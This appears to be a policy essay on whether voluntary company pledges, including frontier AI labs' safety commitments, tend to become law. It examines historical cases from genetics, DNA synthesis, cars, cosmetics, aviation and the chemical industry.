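# Voluntary Industry Commitments as a Route to Regulation, and the Case for Pressing AI Companies First

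## What is a voluntary commitment, and what would show that it led to law?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by one or more companies to do something that no law requires. Chemical manufacturers, airlines and electric utilities made such promises long before AI companies did, often about safety or pollution. Governments later wrote some of the promised practices into law. In other cases, officials shelved a planned rule because the industry had promised to deal with the problem itself.

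The same uncertainty surrounds the promises of frontier AI companies, or labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments from seven AI companies, and Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether these would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But Trump promised the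 same day that the government would not limit AI development, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

### Four kinds of commitment

A pledge's usefulness to a lawmaker depends partly on who wrote it and who can change it. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) sorts Europe's environmental pledges by how far public authorities took part in them. A slightly different division into four kinds suits AI better.

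The loosest kind of voluntary commitment is a policy that a single company writes for itself, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. It is a safety framework, a published policy on how a company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. The company can also revise it. Anthropic issued version 1.0 in September 2023 and version 3.0 in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one of the company's reasons for the February rewrite was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required, but ranks their commitments lowest in its sample for institutional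 design and lists the companies' freedom to revise them as one of the weaknesses.

In a joint industry pledge, companies make the same promise together, usually through a trade association. The standard example is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began among Canadian chemical manufacturers in 1984. An association can expel members who break the code, which gives a joint pledge some force that a single company's policy lacks. The Canadian association had never used that power when Börkey and Lévêque wrote. Most of the joint pledges they studied were weaker still, with no numerical targets and no provision for monitoring or penalties.

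Companies can also negotiate an agreement with a government, as German industry did in 1995 when it promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In return, the government generally promises not to introduce new legislation unless the industry misses its target. European surveys of the mid-1990s counted more than 300 of these agreements. Their legal force varied by country, and in one sample 90% of Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 3% of German ones. Binding agreements are voluntary only in that companies choose whether to sign them. The AI pledges that governments have convened loosely fit this category. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for instance, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without further safeguards (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

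Finally, an outside body can write a standard and invite companies to meet it. One example is SA8000, a certificate for decent working conditions, whose auditors are supposed to interview dismissed workers away from the workplace. This independence seems to help a little. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, summarizes a comparison of 61 environmental programs, mostly American. Third-party programs had slightly stronger requirements than industry programs, and industry programs had stronger administrative requirements than government ones. But two-thirds of the 61 did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirement at all, so it is safer to judge a pledge by its terms than by its type.

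### Four outcomes

Once companies have made a pledge, its relation to law can go in four directions:

- Lawmakers codify the practice, which means that they write what companies already do voluntarily into binding law.
- The pledge fails, and lawmakers replace it with a law.
- The pledge delays a law or weakens it.
- The pledge stands, and no law follows.

Commitments can be codified in licenses as well as in statutes. Dutch authorities negotiated pollution targets with whole industries in the 1990s, had each firm or branch draw up a plan for meeting them, and then wrote the targets into the licenses that individual factories needed. Officials can also learn from a pledge without copying its text into law. *Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden et al., 2013), a review of 47 studies, found that governments may use their experience of an agreement when they develop later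 legislation.

Some governments decide in advance what happens if a voluntary commitment fails. Under a Danish scheme of the 1990s, energy-intensive firms paid less carbon tax if they promised to make certain energy-saving investments. A firm that broke its promise had to repay the tax it had saved and pay the full rate from then on. Most pledges have no such penalty, so when they fail, someone has to notice and then win enough votes to pass a law.

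The German agreement of 1995 illustrates how a voluntary commitment can delay or weaken regulation. In the version signed in 1996, industry promised to use 20% less energy per unit of output by 2005 than in 1990. The federal government then announced that it would refrain from introducing two planned ordinances, on waste heat and on energy audits. Critics noted that the government had at first spoken of cutting carbon dioxide by 25 to 30% in absolute terms. They added that German industry had improved its energy efficiency by 1.8% a year since 1970, while the agreement required an average of only 1.2%. The pledge covered about 70% of industrial energy use, whereas a tax or the waste heat ordinance would have covered all of it.

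That case is easy to classify because the shelved rules had names. Usually they don't, and then it is hard to tell whether a pledge stopped a law, because nobody can observe whether lawmakers would have acted without it. It is also hard to tell whether the public lost anything by not having a law. Bryden et al found little evidence on whether voluntary agreements work better or worse than compulsory rules. A pledge may also delay a law for ten years and then provide the wording for it, in which case the classification depends on when one looks.

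The word "preempt" has two meanings that are easily confused here. Economists and political scientists use it for companies that act voluntarily so that lawmakers or campaigners no longer find a law worth the effort. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), political action burdens consumers, so firms can deter it by restraining themselves just enough. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested a similar idea in experiments on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* American lawyers use "preemption" for the rule by which a federal law overrides state laws. "Heading off regulation" is a clearer name for the first meaning, and "federal preemption" is best kept for the second. Both can occur in the same dispute, since a federal law might both codify a company pledge and override stricter state laws.

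### Why the order of events proves little

If an industry makes a pledge and a law with similar aims follows five years later, the pledge may have helped. But the law could easily have followed even if the pledge had done nothing or had made the law slightly less likely.

A scandal can produce both a voluntary commitment and a law. After a series of major chemical accidents in the early 1980s, Canadian manufacturers started Responsible Care because they feared new national legislation and severe local restrictions on their plants. If a strict chemicals law had followed, the accidents alone could have explained it. Regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules if companies do not act, seems to have a large effect on what companies promise. By 1993 Canadian plants faced assessment by teams of four, including two people from outside the industry. French chemical companies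 adopted Responsible Care in 1990 with no recent major accident and no new law in prospect. They reported on themselves, and their association only recommended the codes of practice that the Canadians had made part of the program.

A comparison of two countries is limited evidence, but Maxwell and colleagues found the same tendency in data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for regulatory threat, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat rose. But people who join conservation groups also vote, so pledges and laws would tend to appear in the same places even if neither influenced the other. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, another IPCC report, goes further and treats policymakers' ability and willingness to regulate as a prerequisite for voluntary agreements, because companies will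 not otherwise believe the threat. If that is right, useful pledges will be concentrated in places where a law was already likely.

Companies sometimes sign commitments when it is already clear that law is coming. In September 2023, eight more companies joined the White House commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and disclosed that the administration was already developing an executive order on AI. The pledges may have shaped that order, but the timing fits just as well with officials who had already decided to act and wanted something in place while the order was being drafted.

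Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a common path from individual company policies to joint commitments and then to law. His example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and federal rules later built on them. The example may be sound, but a remembered success cannot show how common the path is without a count of the pledges that went nowhere. A United Nations inventory from 1998 lists 88 collective environmental commitments by industry around the world, including a set of electricity guidelines whose first item is for the industry "to interest itself" in research on efficient use. A success rate would have to include commitments like these guidelines, even though nobody offers them as a model for AI safety.

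No historical case has a control group, so some doubt will always remain, but three tests can separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones.

The most informative test is whether lawmakers copied the pledge's content, especially its unusual details. Similar general aims are weak evidence, because a pledge and a law on the same subject will both mention testing and risk. If Congress passed a law requiring AI companies to hire an external auditor and set up a board committee for the auditor's reports, the resemblance to the September 2026 accord would probably not be a coincidence. A law that required only "robust internal controls" would not show that the accord had influenced it.

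It also matters whether lawmakers cited the pledge in a bill, a committee report or a debate. A citation shows that they knew of the pledge. It may also show that the pledge influenced them, for example when a sponsor argues that a rule is affordable because the largest companies already comply. But politicians also cite things for show, so a citation is weak evidence if the law copies none of the pledge's content.

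The remaining test is whether the companies that signed the pledge supported or opposed the law. Signatories that already bear the cost of a practice have a reason to want their competitors bound by it, so if they lobbied for the law, the pledge could plausibly have led to it. If they fought the law, their opponents probably contributed more to its passage than the pledge did. Support still needs scrutiny, because a company may back a mild bill to stop a strict one, which would be heading off regulation.

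### The labs-first question

People who want binding safety rules for AI companies can start with the companies or with governments. Labs-first advocacy means seeking safety commitments from the companies before binding rules from governments. Government-first advocacy means seeking binding rules from the start, without waiting for companies to adopt the practice. Choosing between them is harder than finding out whether pledges ever become law, because advocates need to know whether winning a company's commitment leads to a good law sooner, or to a stronger one, than spending the same time and money on persuading legislators.

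Few people hold the "labs-first" position in pure form. When Karnofsky wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023), he had spent months helping to get companies to adopt if-then policies, which promise that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. He also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should "almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves", and that if everyone shared his views, governments would already be enforcing a worldwide pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) promoted the same kind of company policy and denied that it could substitute for regulation.

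Labs-first advocates also disagree about how to treat the companies. Harris, in *Corporate campaigns work*, draws on animal advocacy, where some groups build professional relationships with companies and others rely on petitions, protests and bad publicity. A labs-first advocate might help a lab draft its safety framework or picket its office until it adopts one.

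## Where did voluntary practice become binding law?

Pressing AI companies first is easier to defend if company promises have often become law. Five of the more likely examples come from genetics, DNA manufacturing, cars, cosmetics and aviation. In each, people adopted a safety practice before any law required it, and a government later acted on the same subject. These actions ranged from a nationwide ban to nonbinding advice.

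### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 scientists at a research conference became worried that someone using recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into an infectious one. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risk. No law required the pause, but Paul Berg, one of the scientists behind it, recalled that academic and industrial laboratories observed it universally (cited in Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the work could resume if each experiment had physical and biological containment to match its apparent risk.

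According to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a large motive for the conference was to avoid regulation by outsiders. That threat grew over the following year. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", while opponents in several communities threatened to regulate or ban the work locally. This is slightly at odds with Berg's memory of universal compliance, but both may be right, since Berg was describing a short pause that everyone expected to end.

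Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. They easily pass the test of copied content, because an NIH committee based them on the Asilomar report and kept its central idea of matching containment to risk. They were also stronger than the scientists' agreement, because a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant.

But the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the work they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the Guidelines to all research, public and private. The following May, a committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a statute.

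Congress never passed a law on the research. Members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, with proposals that ranged from licensing laboratories to halting the research. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, and it also failed. Fredrickson attributed the loss of interest to strong appeals from scientists and their organizations, though he was not neutral, since he hoped Congress would not try again. Johnson offers another reason, that after some years of experience many people had come to believe the early estimates of risk were exaggerated.

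The existing rules became looser. In July 1981 NIH exempted experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80% of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had backed the Asilomar recommendations, and another scientist proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

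Some of this loosening was probably a good thing. Fredrickson's main regret was that NIH had issued the Guidelines without a procedure for changing them. They needed revision within six months, but a new version didn't take effect until January 1979. Until then, researchers had to follow containment rules that many experts on infection would have thought unnecessary.

Asilomar therefore fits two of the outcomes described earlier. For scientists with federal grants, the government codified the practice quickly and fairly faithfully. For everyone else, a respected code and widespread voluntary compliance may have helped prevent regulation, although several states and towns passed their own rules, so private laboratories there were subject to some legal requirements.

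### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order for laboratories. A customer could try to order pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2009 two industry groups published codes under which their members would compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer was.

Loke traces the codes to two kinds of pressure. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, new bioterrorism laws and an influential 2004 report on the misuse of biology suggested that further regulation might come. Large pharmaceutical companies, which bought a lot of synthetic DNA, also pushed their suppliers to screen. Agreement was easier than in most industries because four companies controlled 80% of the market.

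The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own guidance in October 2010, within a year of the codes. The guidance was only advice, and Loke judged it weaker than either private code and called this strange. It recommended flagging an order when its closest match was an organism on the federal list of dangerous agents, whereas the larger industry group screened against a broader database of its own.

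Binding rules have come slowly since then. The department revised its guidance in October 2023 to cover shorter sequences and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines, but the guidance remained voluntary. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would require researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened. NIH had used the same method in 1976, attaching a condition to public money. The framework was due to take effect in late April 2025. On May 5 President Trump directed the office by executive order to revise or replace it within 90 days.

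Some members of Congress have tried to require every supplier to screen orders, whoever pays for them. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 expired without a vote. At the end of 2025, 16 years after the companies published their codes, no federal law required suppliers to screen orders from privately funded customers. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to write mandatory screening rules.

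DNA synthesis companies showed that screening was practical, and the government endorsed it, but the step that would have caught a careless supplier was repeatedly delayed. People sometimes cite this as a case of government codifying an industry standard, but "codifying" seems too strong a word.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold about 99% of new cars in the United States promised to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. They made the promise jointly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group.

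Carmakers faced a modest threat of regulation. Consumer advocates had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016, but the agency preferred the carmakers' pledge, which it estimated would make the technology standard three years sooner than formal rulemaking could. A year later it rejected the petition, partly because of the pledge, which up to that point had delayed a law.

By the end of 2023, all 20 carmakers had kept their promise to fit the brakes to at least 95% of their light vehicles. But the required performance was low. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, and it did not have to detect pedestrians.

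Congress ended the stalemate in November 2021 by ordering NHTSA, in the infrastructure law, to set a mandatory standard. The agency issued its rule in April 2024, eight years after the pledge. From September 2029, new light vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. It put the added cost at only about $23 a vehicle because nearly all new cars already had the hardware.

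| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most light vehicles | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down somewhat in low-speed tests | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect and brake for them, day and night |
| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Recalls and civil penalties |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include most of the companies that signed the pledge, said that stopping from such speeds without contact was practically impossible with available technology. It asked NHTSA to reconsider, and in January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule.

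This looks like a poor case for the pledge if judged by who supported the law. The signatories fought the rule, and its demanding parts did not come from their promise. Yet the pledge had put cameras and radar in almost every new car, which made a strict standard look cheap. It's hard to say which effect was larger. If NHTSA had granted the petition in 2016, drivers might have had a binding rule years earlier, though probably a weaker one, because the technology was less mature.

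### Plastic microbeads

Plastic microbeads are tiny particles that cosmetics companies put in face scrubs and toothpaste. They wash down the drain, and many are too small for sewage plants to catch. Unilever announced in December 2012 that it would stop using them by January 2015. Other large companies followed with later deadlines, including Johnson & Johnson, which aimed for the end of 2017.

The companies were responding to campaigners and to researchers, who had found large numbers of the beads in the Great Lakes. Illinois passed the first state ban in June 2014, and several other states copied it. Many of these laws exempted "biodegradable" plastic, which environmental groups saw as a loophole. California left out that exemption when it passed a ban in October 2015, and the industry then faced the prospect of different rules in different states.

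President Obama signed the Microbead-Free Waters Act on December 28, 2015, three years after Unilever's announcement. The Act bans solid plastic particles smaller than five millimeters in rinse-off products if the particles are meant to scrub or clean. Companies had to stop making ordinary cosmetics with microbeads by July 2017 and stop shipping them to other states a year later. Products that also count as nonprescription drugs, such as fluoride toothpaste, got an extra year.

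The law was a little stronger than the pledges. It bound every manufacturer, including small brands and importers that had promised nothing, and its first deadline came six months before Johnson & Johnson's. It also closed the biodegradable loophole. But it did not cover plastic particles in makeup and other leave-on products. Its federal preemption clause stops states from restricting microbeads in rinse-off products in any way that is not identical to the federal rule. The industry's trade association supported the bill and had good reason to, since its largest members had already decided to bear the cost and the bill spared them a patchwork of state laws.

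Of the five cases, this is the closest to the path that labs-first advocates hope for, in which prominent companies go first and a law then binds the rest. But giving up the beads was unusually easy, because ground nutshells and other replacements already existed and no company's main business depended on plastic beads. The state bans also could have produced the federal law even if Unilever had never made its announcement.

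### Early aviation

The first federal aviation rules came from the Air Commerce Act of 1926, so that law is the natural place to check Wildeford's claim about the airlines.

Private standards existed before 1926. The Aero Club of America, a society of wealthy enthusiasts, began licensing airplane pilots in 1909 and had certified 3,544 by 1919, according to Watner's *Chaos in the Air?*, a libertarian essay that draws on an official history of federal air policy. One critic quoted in the essay called the license "a nice card for a gentleman aviator to carry in his pocket". The club could punish unsafe pilots only by excluding them from competitions and record attempts, in which few pilots took part.

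Insurers had more leverage. In 1921 a group of them agreed to cover aircraft against fire, theft and collision only if Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a safety-testing company, had registered the plane. UL also published rules of the air and vetted pilots, who had to pass a medical examination and supply two references. *Safety Takes Flight*, UL's company history, reports that UL had registered 47 pilots and 44 planes by 1925. The country had well over a thousand civil pilots at the time. Only 11 planes received UL's stricter certificate of airworthiness. A private registry couldn't build airways or enforce traffic laws, and even the company history, which has good reason to favor UL, concedes that by 1923 aviation clearly needed the government to manage it.

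Engineers wrote a third set of standards. *Time* reported the completion of an "aircraft safety code" that had taken five years and filled 52 folio pages. The Society of Automotive Engineers had prepared it with the Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, and, in the words of *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, "representatives of all important aeronautical interests". The code covered pilot qualifications and traffic rules, as did the federal regulations of 1926, but that overlap is too general to show that regulators copied the code.

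None of these standards came from airlines, which were barely an industry. *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (Downs) gives more weight to money and politics than to voluntary codes. Several aviation bills had failed in Congress, partly because manufacturers distrusted one another and the industry's lobbyists often could not agree. Then the Kelly Act of 1925 paid private carriers to fly the mail, which drew large investors into aviation. In the same year, General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the Coolidge administration of criminal neglect after a Navy airship crashed. Coolidge, who feared Congress would pass something more expensive, appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board recommended a new aviation bureau in the Commerce Department, and its members took bills to Congress.

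Commercial interests pushed the government to set aviation safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation today. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers Hoover's claim not quite accurate because the industry was so divided.

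Industry influenced the text mostly through people and meetings. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped organize an airmail company and served as its general counsel, wrote much of the language in the House bill and then became the first head of the agency that enforced it. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* says that the first regulations, effective December 31, 1926, grew out of many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the military and the Post Office. Neither FAA history mentions a voluntary code as the source of the regulations.

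The law reached much further than the private schemes had. It made licenses compulsory for commercial planes that crossed state lines and for their pilots, with a civil penalty of $500 for violations. The US Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) exempted pleasure aircraft from licensing but still required them to display an identification mark. By January 1930 the government had approved 287 aircraft designs, each of which a manufacturer could build repeatedly, whereas UL had certified 11 planes individually.

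So the founding law is a poor example of what Wildeford described. A better one came a decade later, with air traffic control.

By the mid-1930s, pilots approaching busy airports such as Newark had to avoid other planes on their own, even in bad weather, and near misses were common. TWA, United, American and other airlines began signing safety agreements with one another for the most crowded routes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce approved the first in September 1935, according to Kraus's *Celebrating 75 Years of Federal Air Traffic Control*. Some operators had not signed, so the Bureau temporarily restricted their instrument flying near airways and airports.

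The Bureau wanted to direct airway traffic itself but had no money for it. Its director, Eugene Vidal, persuaded the airlines to start at once and promised to take over within 90 to 120 days. A group of airlines opened a control station at Newark on December 1, 1935, and added others at Chicago and Cleveland in the spring. On July 6, 1936, about three months later than Vidal had promised, the Bureau took over all three stations and hired their 15 employees as the first federal airway controllers.

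Here the government adopted the airlines' practice, took over their staff and equipment, and then made the practice stricter. The airlines' stations had kept only airline planes apart from one another. Under regulations that took effect in August 1936, any civil pilot flying by instruments on an airway needed an instrument rating, a two-way radio and a flight plan. Few private pilots had the training or the equipment, so the rules largely kept them off the airlines' routes. This made flying safer for the airlines and also reduced the traffic they had to share those routes with.

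Wildeford is right about this episode, with one qualification. A regulator had asked the airlines to fill a gap for a few months and had told them beforehand that it would take over, so they were not running an experiment that regulators later noticed and admired.

### What a handful of cases can show

Five other cases could easily give a gloomier answer. Loke's 2021 search for precedents was more systematic. He collected 20 leads from the internet, the academic literature and colleagues, spent an hour or two on each, and then scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven seemed reasonably similar to AI. He studied six of them and dropped the seventh, the creation of the Air Commerce Act, because he found too little information.

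The six cases include Asilomar, DNA synthesis, and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. The others concern biology journals, synthetic biologists and nanotechnology. Loke concludes that after the first private effort, governments "usually step in to develop and codify rules".

His three examples differ greatly in legal force. After the Second World War, US law made nuclear information secret by default. The NIH Guidelines were a condition of funding, and the 2010 guidance on DNA synthesis was advisory. So only one of the six efforts led to the kind of statute most people have in mind when they hope a pledge will become law. Even in that case, the government had run its own secret nuclear program during the war, so it had little need for Szilard's example to consider secrecy.

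Loke acknowledges that his scores were subjective and that half or more of his cases came from biology, and he was wary of inferring causes from a sequence of events. His list of favorable conditions, such as a visible danger, a small field and the support of respected scientists, also covers only when self-governance starts, not when a law follows.

His set and the five cases here also share the weakness of Wildeford's aviation example. They lean toward efforts that people remember and leave out failures such as European carmakers' promise to cut emissions, so they can show in some detail how a pledge became law but not how often that happens. More case studies are now available, since Karnofsky (2024), in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, released several dozen that were commissioned or collected to inform AI standards, though without a synthesis.

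### What the five cases share

In all five cases, people outside the group were pressing for action when the pledge was made or soon afterward. Towns threatened to ban recombinant DNA work, states banned microbeads, and consumer groups petitioned for a braking rule. None of the cases shows what happens after a pledge when nobody is threatening to regulate.

The binding rules mainly added coverage. A pledge does not bind companies that decline to sign it, and officials often gave this as their reason for acting. For this reason, the Bureau of Air Commerce restricted other pilots in 1935, and Kennedy and Javits wanted the NIH Guidelines extended to private laboratories. DNA synthesis still has this gap, although its largest suppliers have screened orders since 2009.

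Laws seem to have come sooner when the people who made the pledge wanted them, and this seems to have mattered more than how good the pledge was. The airlines wanted federal traffic control and got it seven months after they opened their first station. Cosmetics companies accepted a national ban within three years. Scientists accepted conditions on their grants but fought a statute, and none passed. Carmakers fully kept their braking pledge, then went to court when the government asked for much more. DNA synthesis fits this pattern less well, since its companies had volunteered for stricter screening than the government recommended.

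With so few cases, this could be coincidence. If it isn't, advocates should expect a pledge to help most with a law that requires roughly what the signatories already do. The braking rule is the only one of the five that required far more of the signatories themselves than they had promised, and Congress had to order it written.

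## Where did voluntary programs fail, delay law or take its place?

Chemical manufacturers, carmakers, websites and nuclear power companies all promised to regulate themselves when new rules seemed likely. The nuclear companies did it well. The carmakers missed their target, and most websites did much less than their regulator wanted. The chemical manufacturers are harder to judge, because one part of their program seems to have done nothing to reduce pollution while another became a model for federal rules.

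### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 16,000 people. The next year another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, also had a leak. The share of the American public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. One good company could do little about this on its own. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* recounts that Dow Canada found that people who lived more than six kilometers from its plants judged Dow by their opinion of the whole industry.

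The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Canadian Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified actions, not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody.

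This design encourages free riding, since a company that does nothing still benefits when the industry's reputation improves. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified such collective action problems in the program before anyone had good data on its results.

The industry wanted to avoid costly regulation, but the program did not stop the main environmental laws of the period. In 1986 Congress had required plants to report their toxic releases, and in 1990 it tightened the Clean Air Act. Von Knebel cites an estimate that law required about 13% of the program's content in its early years and about 75% by 2000. This increase may have come from lawmakers following the codes, but they could just as easily have acted for their own reasons while the codes did not change.

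The 1986 reporting law also let researchers check the industry's claims. In a 2000 paper, King and Lenox used the data to compare members with other chemical firms, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business when the program began. Afterward they improved more slowly than nonmembers in the simpler statistical models. In models that compared each firm with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while nonmembers did.

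King and Lenox gave two reasons for caution about the negative result. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look like heavier polluters. The program may also have drawn public attention to nonmembers and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would miss the program's main benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, raised a different problem. Companies choose whether to join, and a company that joins because it is struggling with pollution makes the program look worse than it is. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method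 assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

Their data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, which they used because employee numbers roughly track output. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel more than a year of the industry's normal improvement. The two papers' methods differ enough that their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the early program did not cut pollution. But it may have done more for safety. In a 2013 paper, the same two economists estimated that membership cut a plant's risk of an accident by about two thirds.

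The association later required outside audits and threatened to expel companies that did not complete them. An industry spokesman responded to the research in a student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes. King was encouraged, and reported in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But companies could choose their own auditors, and von Knebel cites a 2019 study that found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

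The program's clearest influence on law came from its Security Code. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, officials feared that terrorists would strike chemical plants, and an Army study estimated that a single attack could endanger up to 2.4 million people. The association's 2002 code required members to sort their plants into four tiers by risk and conduct a "security vulnerability assessment" of each, starting with the riskiest. Members then had to fix the weaknesses and have an outsider verify the work.

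Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued them the following year. According to von Knebel, the department copied the vulnerability assessment, including its name, from the industry's voluntary code, along with risk tiers, periodic audits and roughly the same sequence of steps. Such detailed copying is good evidence that the code influenced the standards. Unlike the code, the standards relied on the department's own inspectors, and their list of chemicals came mostly from an environmental program.

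The code may also have helped weaken the chemical security law. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would have pushed plants toward safer chemicals and processes. The industry lobbied against it while presenting voluntary action as faster than regulation, and the bill never reached a floor vote. Congress passed a less strict law in 2006 that took much of its content from the voluntary program. The law barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so the department couldn't insist on safer chemicals. Congress let the regulatory program expire in July 2023.

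### The European carmakers' promise

In the mid-1990s, European Union governments wanted new cars to emit an average of no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. Cars sold in 1995 averaged about 186 grams. In July 1998, the European carmakers' association offered to reach 140 grams by 2008, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, accepted. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon promised to reach the same level by 2009.

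The Commission explicitly threatened to propose a law if the carmakers failed, but the threat was distant and the promise carried no fines. The target applied to the association's members as a group, so a company that sold heavy cars had no target of its own and could hope that makers of small cars would make the cuts.

By 2008 the average new car emitted about 154 grams, so the carmakers had delivered about 70% of the cut. The Commission had already announced in February 2007 that it would legislate. It proposed the regulation that December, and the regulation was adopted in April 2009. Each manufacturer got its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars, with fines that rose to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. The overall target was 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015.

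| Average for new cars | Deadline | When Europe reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 g/km | 2008, under the industry's promise | 2010, to within half a gram |
| 130 g/km | 2015, under the regulation | 2013 |
| 120 g/km | 2005, or 2010 at the latest, under the governments' goal | 2015 |

If the Commission had proposed a law in July 1998 instead of accepting the offer, it would have acted nearly nine and a half years earlier than it did. At the same pace, the law would have passed in late 1999 and started to bind carmakers in about 2002 instead of 2012.

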